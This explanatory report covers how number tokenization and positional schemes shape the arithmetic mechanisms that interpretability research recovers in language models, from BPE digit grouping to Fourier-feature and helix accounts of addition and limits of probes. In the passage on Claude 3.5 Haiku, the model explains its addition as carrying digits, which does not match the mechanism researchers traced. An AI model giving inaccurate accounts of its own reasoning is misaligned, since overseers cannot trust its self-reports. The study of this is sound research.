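# How tokenization, positional encoding and number formats affect how readable a language model's computations are

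## What does a language model receive, and when is its computation readable?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A fixed procedure, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, word fragments, single digits or groups of digits. The network then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a positional scheme supplies the tokens' order. Engineers choose the tokenizer, the positional scheme and the number format before training begins. Meister (2026) observes in *TokEval*, a suite of tests for tokenizers, that developers usually pick a tokenizer by a few rules of thumb and rarely revisit the choice.

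The choice matters to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A language model's procedure for adding two numbers is a product of training, and researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards from the network's internal vectors. That procedure depends partly on the units the network had to work with. Addition is a different problem for a model that receives 347 as one indivisible symbol than for one that receives a 3, a 4 and a 7. It takes experiments to find out whether one of the two resulting procedures is easier for an outsider to follow.

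### From text to tokens

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, illustrate the difference with the input "347 + 231 =". Single-digit tokenization makes each digit its own token, so the model receives eight tokens (3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =). Three-digit tokenization puts up to three digits in each token, so the model receives four (347, +, 231, =). The answer, 578, takes three tokens under the first scheme and one under the second. These counts ignore spaces, which can add tokens to a real prompt. Tokenizers often attach a space to the word that follows it, but Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 uses a separate token for a space before a number, and that Anthropic's Claude models appear to do the same.

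Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a text compression method. In the procedure Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*, the vocabulary starts with individual characters (strictly, the bytes that encode them). The algorithm counts every adjacent pair in a large sample of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, replaces the pair with that token throughout the sample, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the designers chose in advance. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

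A toy sample of four numbers, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2020, shows what this does to digits. The pair 2-0 occurs six times, more than any other, so the first merge makes "20" a token. The pair 20-20 now occurs twice and every other pair once, so the next merge creates "2020". The number 2020 is then a single token, while 2021 still takes three (20, 2, 1), because 2020 was more common in the sample.

Real vocabularies built this way have the same defect. Singh and Strouse plotted which three-digit strings had their own token in the tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Nearly all the multiples of ten did, but there was otherwise no clear structure. Such a vocabulary can have a token for 710 but not for 711, and it splits different four-digit numbers in different places.

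Designers now prevent this with pretokenization, a rule that splits the text into chunks before BPE starts. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries, which limits the tokens that can form. According to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's rule separates out runs of one to three digits, so no token can contain four. Such a rule sets only the maximum number of digits in a token. Meister trained five tokenizers with UnigramLM, which prunes a large candidate vocabulary instead of building one up through merges, and none learned a token with more than one digit, even where the rule allowed three.

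*Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists vocabularies of 128,000 entries for DeepSeek-3.2 and about 200,000 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and the model card *Gemma 4 31B* gives 262,000 for Google's Gemma 4. Number tokens make up a tiny part of each vocabulary, since ten entries cover the single digits and 1,110 cover every string of one, two or three digits.

### How current models split numbers

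Model families mostly follow one of two conventions. One is to split numbers into single digits. Qwen does this, as did Google's PaLM and Meta's early Llama models, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026). Token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) put Gemma in the same group, with one token for 9, two for 10 and three for 100. Mistral's counts also grow by one with each digit. Google's Gemini probably belongs here too, at least in versions up to 2025, since *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) states that it shares Gemma's tokenizer. New models still use this convention. For example, the Japanese LLM-jp-4 splits every number into digits, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

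GPT-4o, gpt-oss and the newer Llama models use three-digit tokenization, with a token for every string of one, two or three digits. Microsoft's Phi-4 also groups up to three digits, as *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) found by running the numbers 1 to 1,000 through five tokenizers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) contrasts Olmo 3, an open model that mostly groups digits the same way, with Qwen3, which splits numbers character by character.

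For Claude the evidence is indirect, because Anthropic's public interface returns only a count of tokens. In September 2026, Desyatirikov submitted numbers of one to forty digits, adding one digit at a time. The count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on, which fits groups of three starting from the left. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the same counts for strings of digits. However, Anthropic describes the counts as estimates, and a tokenizer that shifted its boundaries as the number grew could produce the same series.

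The direction of grouping can change how numbers longer than three digits are split. GPT-4o groups digits from the left, so it splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. Arcee's Trinity Large model groups them from the right and splits the same number into 1, 234 and 567 (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Grouping from the right matches the way people place commas, so the last token always counts units, the one before it thousands, and so on. With grouping from the left, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it, so the token 123 stands for 123,000 in 123456 and for 1,230,000 in 1234567.

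Models in the same family can tokenize numbers differently, so any comparison between models has to name the version. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 uses groups of three. *Categorical Perception* reports a separate token for each digit in a Phi model, but Phi-4 groups digits. According to Singh and Strouse, Claude 2.1 still had the irregular number tokens of plain BPE in 2023.

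### From tokens to a prediction

Each token has an index in the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up one row of a table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector whose entries are learned during training. The model does no arithmetic on the index. The table's design doesn't place the row for 347 near the row for 348, or make either row reflect the number's size, so any such pattern comes from training.

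Llama 3 has a separate embedding for each integer from 0 to 999, so it can store facts about 347 in the embedding for 347. A model with a separate token for each digit has only ten digit embeddings, so it has to assemble 347 inside the network. It cannot do this before the position of the 7, because a typical language model processes each position using only that position and the ones before it. At the position of the 3, the model cannot yet tell whether the number is 3, 34 or 347.

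The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, consists of a stack of layers, and each layer reads the stream and adds something to it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector at one position on entering layer $l$. The term $a_l$ comes from attention, which compares the current position with earlier ones and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The term $m_l$ comes from a small feed-forward network that works on that position alone. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, information that an early layer adds can stay available to a much later one. Researchers usually look for intermediate results in this vector.

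Attention also needs to know where tokens stand. Under single-digit tokenization, 347 and 743 consist of the same three tokens, and only their order tells them apart. Four positional schemes recur in the research:

- Learned absolute positions add a second trained vector to each embedding, a different one for every position in the text.
- ALiBi (attention with linear biases) lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them.
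- RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates the vectors that attention compares, by angles that depend on position, so that the effect of position on their match depends on how far apart the tokens are.
- NoPE gives a layer or a whole model no explicit positional signal, and leaves order to reach it indirectly, through the rule that each position has access only to earlier ones.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, here the one for "=", to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With three-digit tokenization, the model must give 578 a high probability in one pass. A single-digit model has to produce only the 5 in that pass. The program running it then appends the 5 to the input and runs the network again for the 7, and then for the 8. This difference in output affects training separately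 from the difference in input.

### What makes a computation readable

A language model may compute intermediate quantities between the embeddings and the answer. When a person adds 347 and 231 on paper, one such quantity is the carry from the units column, which is 0 because 7 and 1 make 8. In this report, a computation is readable if a stated method recovers such a quantity from the model's vectors, and if changing that quantity changes the output as predicted. Suppose a researcher finds where a model holds the carry and sets it to 1. The tens digit should then go up by one and the other digits should stay the same, so the model should answer 588 instead of 578. An answer such as 412 would show only that the edit had disrupted the computation.

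Researchers usually recover a quantity with a linear probe. They run the model on many sums, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and label each recorded vector with the true value of the quantity. They then train a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. Baeumel and colleagues, for instance, used the vector at "=" to train a separate probe at each layer for the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the sum itself from the two numbers, and its success would then be little evidence of what the model had computed.

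Accuracy alone misleads when the number of possible answers varies. Guessing whether a number is odd or even succeeds half the time, and guessing its last digit succeeds one time in ten. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, who probed number embeddings for residue classes (all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by $T$), therefore report Cohen's kappa. For $T$ classes of equal size it is

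$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect score. Their transformer reached a kappa of 0.85 for $T = 10$, that is, for the last digit. Chance is 0.1, so the accuracy was 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.865, or 86.5 percent. The correction is large when there are few classes: an accuracy of 60 percent gives a kappa of 0.56 for the last digit and only 0.2 for odd against even.

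A probe needs labels, so it finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a second network that takes an internal vector $x$, rewrites it as a long list of features $f$ of which only a few are active at once, and rebuilds the vector from that list. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

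where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector and the second term penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily. The hope is that each feature stands for one thing, and researchers guess what by collecting the inputs that activate it. The guess is a hypothesis about the feature. The rebuilt vector is also imperfect, and anything the SAE drops is lost to whoever studies only its features.

Researchers intervene on a model's computation to find out what its output depends on. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy an internal vector from one run into the other. For example, the recipient might be "347 + 231 =", whose answer is 578, and the donor "347 + 235 =", whose answer is 582. Only the donor's units column produces a carry. If copying the whole vector at "=" late in a three-digit model changes the output from 578 to 582, the output depends on that vector. This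 doesn't show that the model keeps a carry there, because the copied vector also holds the donor's units digit and perhaps its finished answer. To test for the carry, researchers must change only the part of the vector that the probe or the SAE associates with it and check whether the model outputs 588.

A model can contain information that a tool fails to find or that the model itself does not use. If a model's thousand number embeddings all differ from one another, each one determines its number, and so a lookup table could recover the number's last digit, parity and every other property. A linear probe may still fail on the same embeddings, because it can succeed only when flat boundaries separate the vectors for different answers. Baeumel and colleagues say of their own experiment that a failed probe shows only that a digit is not accessible to that kind of probe, and that the information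 may still be there. They also ran more flexible, non-linear probes, which reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

A probe can also succeed on information that the model doesn't use. In the sentence "Room 347 is on the third floor", a probe might well detect that 347 is odd, even though nothing the model writes next depends on it. Only an intervention can distinguish a quantity the model uses from one that is merely present, and it must come with a prediction of what the new output will be.

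## How does splitting numbers into tokens change the arithmetic a model learns?

A model that receives numbers in groups of three digits adds in base 1000. Ordinary base 10 has ten symbols, and each place is worth ten times the place to its right. Three-digit tokenization gives the model a thousand symbols instead, and each place is worth a thousand times the next. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, state the general form: cutting a base-$p$ number into groups of $c$ digits, counted from the right, turns it into a number in base $p^c$. If the digits from the right are $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, group $i$ has the value

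$$t_i = \sum_{j=0}^{c-1} x_{ic+j}\, p^{\,j}$$

and the whole number is $\sum_i t_i\,(p^c)^i$. For 347,912 the groups are 912 and 347, and the number is 912 + 347 × 1000. Real tokenizers depart from this slightly. Llama 3, for instance, has separate tokens for 7, 07 and 007, which a strict base-1000 system would treat as one symbol.

Addition then follows the school method, with groups in place of columns. In the notation of Fu and colleagues, group $i$ of the answer is

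$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where "mod 1000" means the remainder on division by 1000. The carry $\gamma_i$ is 1 if the group to the right came to 1000 or more, and otherwise 0. Take 347,912 + 231,455. The right-hand groups give 912 + 455 = 1367, so the model has to write 367 and carry 1. The left-hand groups give 347 + 231 + 1 = 579. The answer is 579,367, in two tokens.

Adding in base 1000, where each three-digit group is a single symbol, removes some of the carries a person would make. On paper, 347 + 285 takes two carries, one out of the units column and one out of the tens. In base 1000 it takes none, because both numbers and the answer, 632, are single symbols. A researcher who searches a three-digit model for the carry out of the units column may be looking for something the model doesn't need to compute. But the addition table is much larger, with a million pairs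 of groups compared with a hundred pairs of digits in base 10.

Carries between groups also create a problem of order, because a language model writes its answer from left to right and so needs each carry before it has written the groups that produce it. In 1,500,700 + 2,499,400, the first token of the answer depends on the last groups. The sum 700 + 400 exceeds 1000 and sends a carry to the left, where 500 + 499 makes exactly 999 and passes the carry on, so the leading 1 + 2 becomes 4. Feng and colleagues give a rule that finds any carry without working through the columns one by one. To find the carry into a column, the rule starts at the next column to the right and moves right, skipping every column that sums to exactly one less than the base. The carry is 1 if the first remaining column reaches the base by itself, and 0 if it doesn't or if no column remains. With random numbers, a column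 is skipped one time in ten in base 10 but only one time in a thousand in base 1000, so long chains of carries become rare. Feng and colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand to carry out this rule, which proves that a suitable network exists but gives no evidence that training finds one.

### When the groups do not line up

All of this assumes that digits are grouped from the right. GPT-4o and some other models group them from the left, so the group boundaries in the two addends and the answer can fail to line up. Singh and Strouse tested the effect on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 90 random additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, preceded by eight solved examples. The models grouped plain digits from the left, as usual. Inserting commas every three digits from the right forced right-to-left grouping, because no token in the vocabulary contained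 both a comma and a digit. With the commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, which suggests that commas did not help mainly because people write large numbers with them. The extra steps of computation that come with added tokens do not seem to explain the gain either. When Singh and Strouse put separators at the left-to-right boundaries, which added the same number of tokens, accuracy did not recover.

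Nearly all of GPT-3.5's loss in accuracy came from sums whose answer had more digits than either addend. With left-to-right groups, it scored 8.25 percent on those sums, and almost every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In one of Singh and Strouse's examples, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the model receives 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and has to write 118, 315, 36. The leading groups give 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry from the next pair makes it 1183. The first output token holds only three digits, 118, so the 3, which is the fourth digit of the answer, has to go in the next token. Singh and Strouse suspected that this kind of misalignment caused the errors, but they couldn't trace the mechanism without access to the models' internals.

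When digits are grouped from right to left, the models' rare errors look like mistakes in base-1000 arithmetic. Of 25 wrong answers in 1,300 problems, 24 were off by one, and each of these errors fell on the last digit of a token, where a carry from the group to its right arrives. Accuracy also did not fall as the number of base-10 carries rose, which is what one would expect if most of those carries happen inside a token and are not separate steps.

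Later versions of GPT-3.5 showed the effect just as strongly. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 showed it much less, but GPT-4 Turbo, presumably a smaller model, showed it more than that version did. Prompting GPT-3.5 to copy out the problem with commas before answering restored most of the lost accuracy, so a model that works through a problem in writing could in principle regroup the digits itself. Developers still use both grouping directions, as in GPT-4o and Trinity Large. The percentages come from 2023 models and don't indicate how accurately current models add.

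### Addition by rotation

A network can add in base 1000 without memorising a million sums, by representing numbers as angles and adding the angles. On a circle of period $T$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/T$, so numbers with the same remainder on division by $T$ share a point. With $T = 10$, whole numbers fall on ten points 36 degrees apart, and a number's last digit determines which one.

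In 36 + 59, the 36 sits at the mark for 6, which is 216 degrees, and the 59 at the mark for 9, which is 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The mark at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of the answer, 95. Passing the top of the circle discards the ten, so the rotation gives the remainder without a separate step.

A network's vectors hold coordinates, not angles. The coordinates of a point on the circle are the cosine and sine of its angle, and the network would have to combine them by the trigonometric identities

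$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

For 36 the cosine and sine are −0.809 and −0.588, and for 59 they are 0.809 and −0.588. The first identity gives −1 and the second gives 0, which are the coordinates of the point at 180 degrees. Each identity multiplies a coordinate of one addend by a coordinate of the other.

Circles of period 2 and 5 together also give the last digit. On the circle of period 2, 36 is even and 59 is odd, so the sum is odd. On the circle of period 5, 36 leaves remainder 1 and 59 leaves remainder 4, so the sum is a multiple of 5. An odd multiple of 5 ends in 5. But 95, 85 and 5 fall on the same point of each of these circles, so the network also needs some measure of size, such as a circle of period 100 or a direction along which the vector moves steadily as the number grows. Neighbouring numbers are easy to confuse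 on a circle of period 100 because they lie only 3.6 degrees apart, but the measure can be rough, since an estimate within four of the true sum leaves only one candidate with the right last digit. Directions along which the vector moves back and forth periodically as the number increases are called Fourier features, and short periods are called high frequencies.

### What networks learn from sums alone

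Fu and colleagues tested whether tokenization determines if such circles appear. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters from scratch, each on 3 billion tokens of addition problems alone, with a training signal only from the answers. In one task, the addends had up to nine digits, so a number took up to three tokens. In the other, all addends and sums were at most 999, so every number was one token. They ran each task with two random seeds for each of two optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights), AdamW and the newer Muon.

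The nine-digit task produced the same structure every time. The number embeddings had sharp peaks at the expected periods under both optimizers, and linear probes recovered a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Fu and colleagues also trained a probe that projects each embedding onto a circle and classifies it by angle alone, the arrangement that addition by rotation would use. This probe identified the last digit of held-out numbers 84 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent on embeddings from the three-digit task, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

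In the three-digit task, the outcome depended on the optimizer and the seed. Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. One AdamW run first fitted its training problems and then, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, abruptly improved on unseen problems, a pattern called grokking, while the other AdamW run never did. The linear probes stayed near chance throughout, so even the network that generalised did so without embeddings that a linear probe could classify by remainder.

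Fu and colleagues start their explanation from the carry rule. In a multi-token sum, each output token is a remainder after division by 1000. For example, the right-hand groups 912 and 455 give the token 367, and so do 112 and 255, although their totals differ by 1000. A network that represents numbers as points on a line has to learn this jump at 1000, whereas a suitable circle wraps around there automatically. Any pattern that repeats every 1000 is a sum of waves whose periods divide 1000 evenly, such as 2, 5 and 10. These networks also use the same table of vectors to read input tokens and score possible outputs, so the requirements of the output task directly shape the embeddings.

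One-token sums contain no such jump. The equation 347 + 231 = 578 is true in ordinary arithmetic, modulo 1000 and modulo 1111, as is every other sum in the task, because none exceeds 999. A straight line, any sufficiently large circle and a lookup table all fit the training data equally well, so the starting weights and the optimizer determine which one the network learns.

The argument explains why the periods 2, 5 and 10 are available, but not why they must become the strongest. Its best support is that the periods changed when Fu and colleagues changed the number base. The contrast between the tasks might instead come from repetition, which could encourage memorising on its own. The three-digit task has only about 500,000 distinct problems, and each network was trained on each of them roughly a thousand times, whereas there are so many nine-digit problems that they would almost never repeat.

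Fu and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the task fixed. They trained networks on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that cut numbers into groups of three digits and one that gave most numbers a single token. Only the networks trained with the first tokenizer developed the periodic embeddings and could be probed successfully. This is a small version of an experiment that Singh and Strouse had called for, which would keep the architecture and data the same and change how numbers are split. However, a vocabulary with a token for every six-digit number needs about a million entries, so each number appears far less often in training, which may account for part of the result.

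These experiments meet only half of the standard for a readable computation. The probes recover a number's remainder from the embeddings, but Fu and colleagues did not alter the embeddings to test whether the answers change as predicted. Tokenization clearly affects what a probe can find in such a network, but whether the network adds by rotating remains open.

### Addition in pretrained models

Language models whose numbers are single tokens have regular structure, though the three-digit task might suggest otherwise. This is because they learn from ordinary text, which Fu and colleagues found is enough by itself to produce periodic number embeddings.

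Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already observed the contrast between the two kinds of training in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, on sums of numbers up to 260, each a single token. It answered 99.74 percent of held-out problems correctly. The same architecture trained on the sums from random weights reached 94.44 percent, had no Fourier features, and was often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from random weights reached 53.95 percent. With pretrained embeddings that were kept fixed, it reached 100 percent with all five random seeds.

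Zhou and colleagues converted the pretrained model's intermediate vectors into scores for output tokens to see how it arrives at an answer. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring number was seldom right but often within 10 of the right answer, and later layers corrected it. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near the answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93, the feed-forward network in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers.

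They then removed either the low frequencies (long periods) or the high frequencies (short periods) from what the attention layers and the feed-forward layers add to the residual stream. Accuracy on held-out problems changed as follows.

| Layers filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

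The kind of error is more informative than the number of errors. Without the low frequencies in its feed-forward layers, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the correct last digit. Without the high frequencies in attention, its answers were off by less than 6. Each filter damaged the part of the answer that the theory predicted, which is much stronger evidence than peaks in the embeddings. Fu and colleagues later proved that such peaks can be present even when no linear probe can recover the remainder.

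Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same structure in three models that had no extra training on sums: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and described the vector for a number $a$ by just nine quantities,

$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

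where each period contributes its own cosine and sine. A circle combined with steady movement in one direction traces a helix, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

Their main test is a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the vector at that number's token with one for the intended number, and measured how much the score of the intended answer rose. The real vector raised it by 8.34 and the nine-quantity reconstruction by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the best general-purpose nine-dimensional summary of the vectors and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the reconstruction. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. By the same test, a helix for the sum $a+b$ accounted well for the vector at the "=" sign.

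Kantamneni and Tegmark use these and finer tests to reconstruct the procedure in GPT-J. Attention in layers 9 to 14 copies the helices of both numbers to the "=" position, feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They identify this procedure as "Clock", the name earlier studies of small networks used for addition by rotation. However, they report that they could not find the step in which the model applies the trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

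*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a different picture. It also covers GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3, and examines individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance on any one operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's remainder or to the range it falls in. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. Each neuron adds only a little to the score of the right token, so the answer depends on many of them together, a collection that Nikankin and colleagues call a bag of heuristics.

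Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and had a smaller effect on other problems. Most answers stayed correct, as one would expect if several rules support each answer. Nikankin and colleagues consider the Fourier account correct but incomplete, since many of the rules use periodic features.

In a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They used a tool related to the sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features, then followed how the features influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel pathways. In the approximate pathway, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the pathway for the exact last digit, a feature that responds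 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the pathways produce 95, the sum near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers also intervened on the last-digit feature in a text that contains no explicit sum. The feature was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication follows from the volume number and the journal's starting date. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which has the last digit expected from 9 + 9 = 18. This meets both parts of the standard for a readable computation, at least for one quantity in one example. When asked how it had reached 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which does not match the method it used.

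### One algorithm or many rules

All four studies find a rough estimate of the answer's size alongside exact information about its remainder. None finds the column-by-column method that children learn, or a mechanism that needs a separate carry. In 36 + 59, the tens digit is 9 rather than 8 because the estimate is near 92, so the carry is implicit in the estimate. An experimenter could not switch the carry on or off by editing a single quantity.

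Kantamneni and Tegmark describe this as one coherent algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues describe it as many unrelated rules, even though some of the models they studied are the same. Some of the disagreement is about the level of description. For example, if a neuron's input rises and falls with period 10 as the sum increases, and the neuron becomes active only near the top of the wave, then it responds to sums that end in one particular digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit waves to the neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues classify neurons by when they become active, so both could describe this neuron correctly. Each method is also biased toward the answer it produced, since the first fits periods chosen beforehand and the second sorts neurons into categories that people devised.

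The two accounts differ over the multiplication in the trigonometric identities. A model that rotates has to multiply the coordinates of the two addends, or do something equivalent. A model with a bag of rules can instead store an entry for each pair of last digits, a hundred at most. The entry for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like part of such a table, although it comes from a different model and from a tool that breaks everything into discrete features. Good evidence shows that the addends and the answer are arranged on circles in GPT-J, but nobody has shown how the model gets from the addends to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be one of several methods working together.

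The studies also differ on which layers compute the exact part. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remainders mainly to attention layers, whereas in GPT-J attention mostly moves information and the feed-forward layers compute. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues studied another model, GPT-2-XL, which had extra training on addition. Another possible reason is that some late attention layers in GPT-J pass on an answer that feed-forward layers have already built. If this also happens in GPT-2-XL, filtering its attention layers would damage the last digit even though the feed-forward layers computed it.

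In these experiments, GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 received each number as a single token and answered with a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma 2, to need additional steps because they have to assemble each number first. Nikankin and colleagues say a model with single-digit tokenization might learn methods closer to the reliable ones people use, which depend on access to separate digits.

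## Does a regular pattern in number embeddings show what the model can use?

Researchers can find periodic patterns in a model's number embeddings without giving it any sums to compute. They line up the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 and measure how strongly the entries rise and fall at each frequency, which gives the Fourier spectrum of the embeddings. In every pretrained model that Fu and colleagues examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, this spectrum has peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The peaks don't establish that these models have sorted numbers by parity and last digit, even though addition by rotation would use the same periods.

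Write $e(n)$ for the embedding of the number $n$, and $N$ for the number of embeddings. In the spectrum, the power at a frequency $\nu$ is

$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\left( \Big\lVert \sum_n e(n)\cos(2\pi\nu n) \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_n e(n)\sin(2\pi\nu n) \Big\rVert^2 \right)$$

The cosine and sine are waves that complete $\nu$ cycles each time $n$ goes up by one. If an embedding entry rises and falls in step with either wave, the terms of that sum add up, and otherwise they mostly cancel. The squared lengths combine the results for all the entries. A spike at period $T$ is a peak in the power at $\nu = 1/T$ relative to neighbouring frequencies. It means some part of the embedding repeats, at least roughly, every $T$ numbers.

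A pattern that repeats every $T$ numbers may not be a smooth wave, so it can also have power at multiples of $1/T$. Fu and colleagues add up the power at $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$ and call the total $\Phi_T$. For $T = 10$, this total includes the power at 2/10 and 5/10, which correspond to periods of 5 and 2.

### Why a spike is not enough

A linear probe for the last digit works well when the ten residue classes form separate groups. How separate they are depends on the distance between the class averages (the between-class scatter) and on how widely the members of each class spread around their own average (the within-class scatter). Fu and colleagues prove that the between-class scatter equals exactly $\Phi_T/N$, so $\Phi_T$ does not depend on the within-class scatter.

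Their Theorem 1 follows from this. It has two parts, for any $T$ that divides $N$:

- If $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear probe can recover the remainder of $n$ on division by $T$ better than chance.
- For any power $C$, however large, and any margin $\varepsilon$, however small, there are embeddings with $\Phi_T > C$ on which no linear classifier has an accuracy above $1/T + \varepsilon$.

A probe that tells classes apart by their averages, such as the logistic regression that Fu and colleagues use, therefore needs power at period $T$ to succeed, but that power doesn't guarantee success. Other probes can do better than chance without it. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the one-entry embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even and the odd numbers both average zero, so $\Phi_2 = 0$, but a probe that labels negative entries even and positive entries odd still classifies four of the six correctly.

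To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings with a single entry,

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m$$

where $r$ is the remainder of $n$ on division by $T$, and $m$ counts how many whole blocks of $T$ numbers come before it. With $T = 4$, the number 9 has $r = 1$ and $m = 2$. The table gives the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 15 for $A = 1$ and two values of $B$.

| Remainder | Numbers | Embeddings, $B = 0.1$ | Embeddings, $B = 10$ |
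|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 10, 20, 30 |
| 1 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1, 11, 21, 31 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | 2, 12, 22, 32 |
| 3 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | 3, 13, 23, 33 |

With $B = 0.1$, cuts at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 separate the four classes perfectly. With $B = 10$, the classes interleave because the remainders repeat in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 along the line. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most four intervals, one for each remainder, so it can get at most 7 of the 16 numbers right. Its advantage over chance comes from the ends of the intervals and shrinks as the list grows. With 1,000 numbers, it can get at most 253 right, or 25.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

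The power at period 4 is the same in both cases. Changing $B$ shifts all four class averages by the same amount, so they stay one unit apart, the between-class scatter stays at 1.25, and $\Phi_4$ stays at 16 × 1.25 = 20. In a list this short, the large jumps between blocks also add power at neighbouring frequencies, and with $B = 10$ this added power would hide the peak on a plot. In a longer version by Fu and colleagues, with the numbers 0 to 999 and $T = 10$, the peak stays visible but the best linear accuracy falls to about 11 percent.

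### Similar spikes in very different systems

The gap between spikes and probes also appears in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures with roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using the Llama 3 tokenizer. These included a transformer and two recurrent networks, which read text in order and keep a running summary of it. The recurrent networks were Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, and an LSTM, a design from 1997. For comparison, they also computed the spectrum after replacing each number's embedding with a single value, the number's frequency in the training text.

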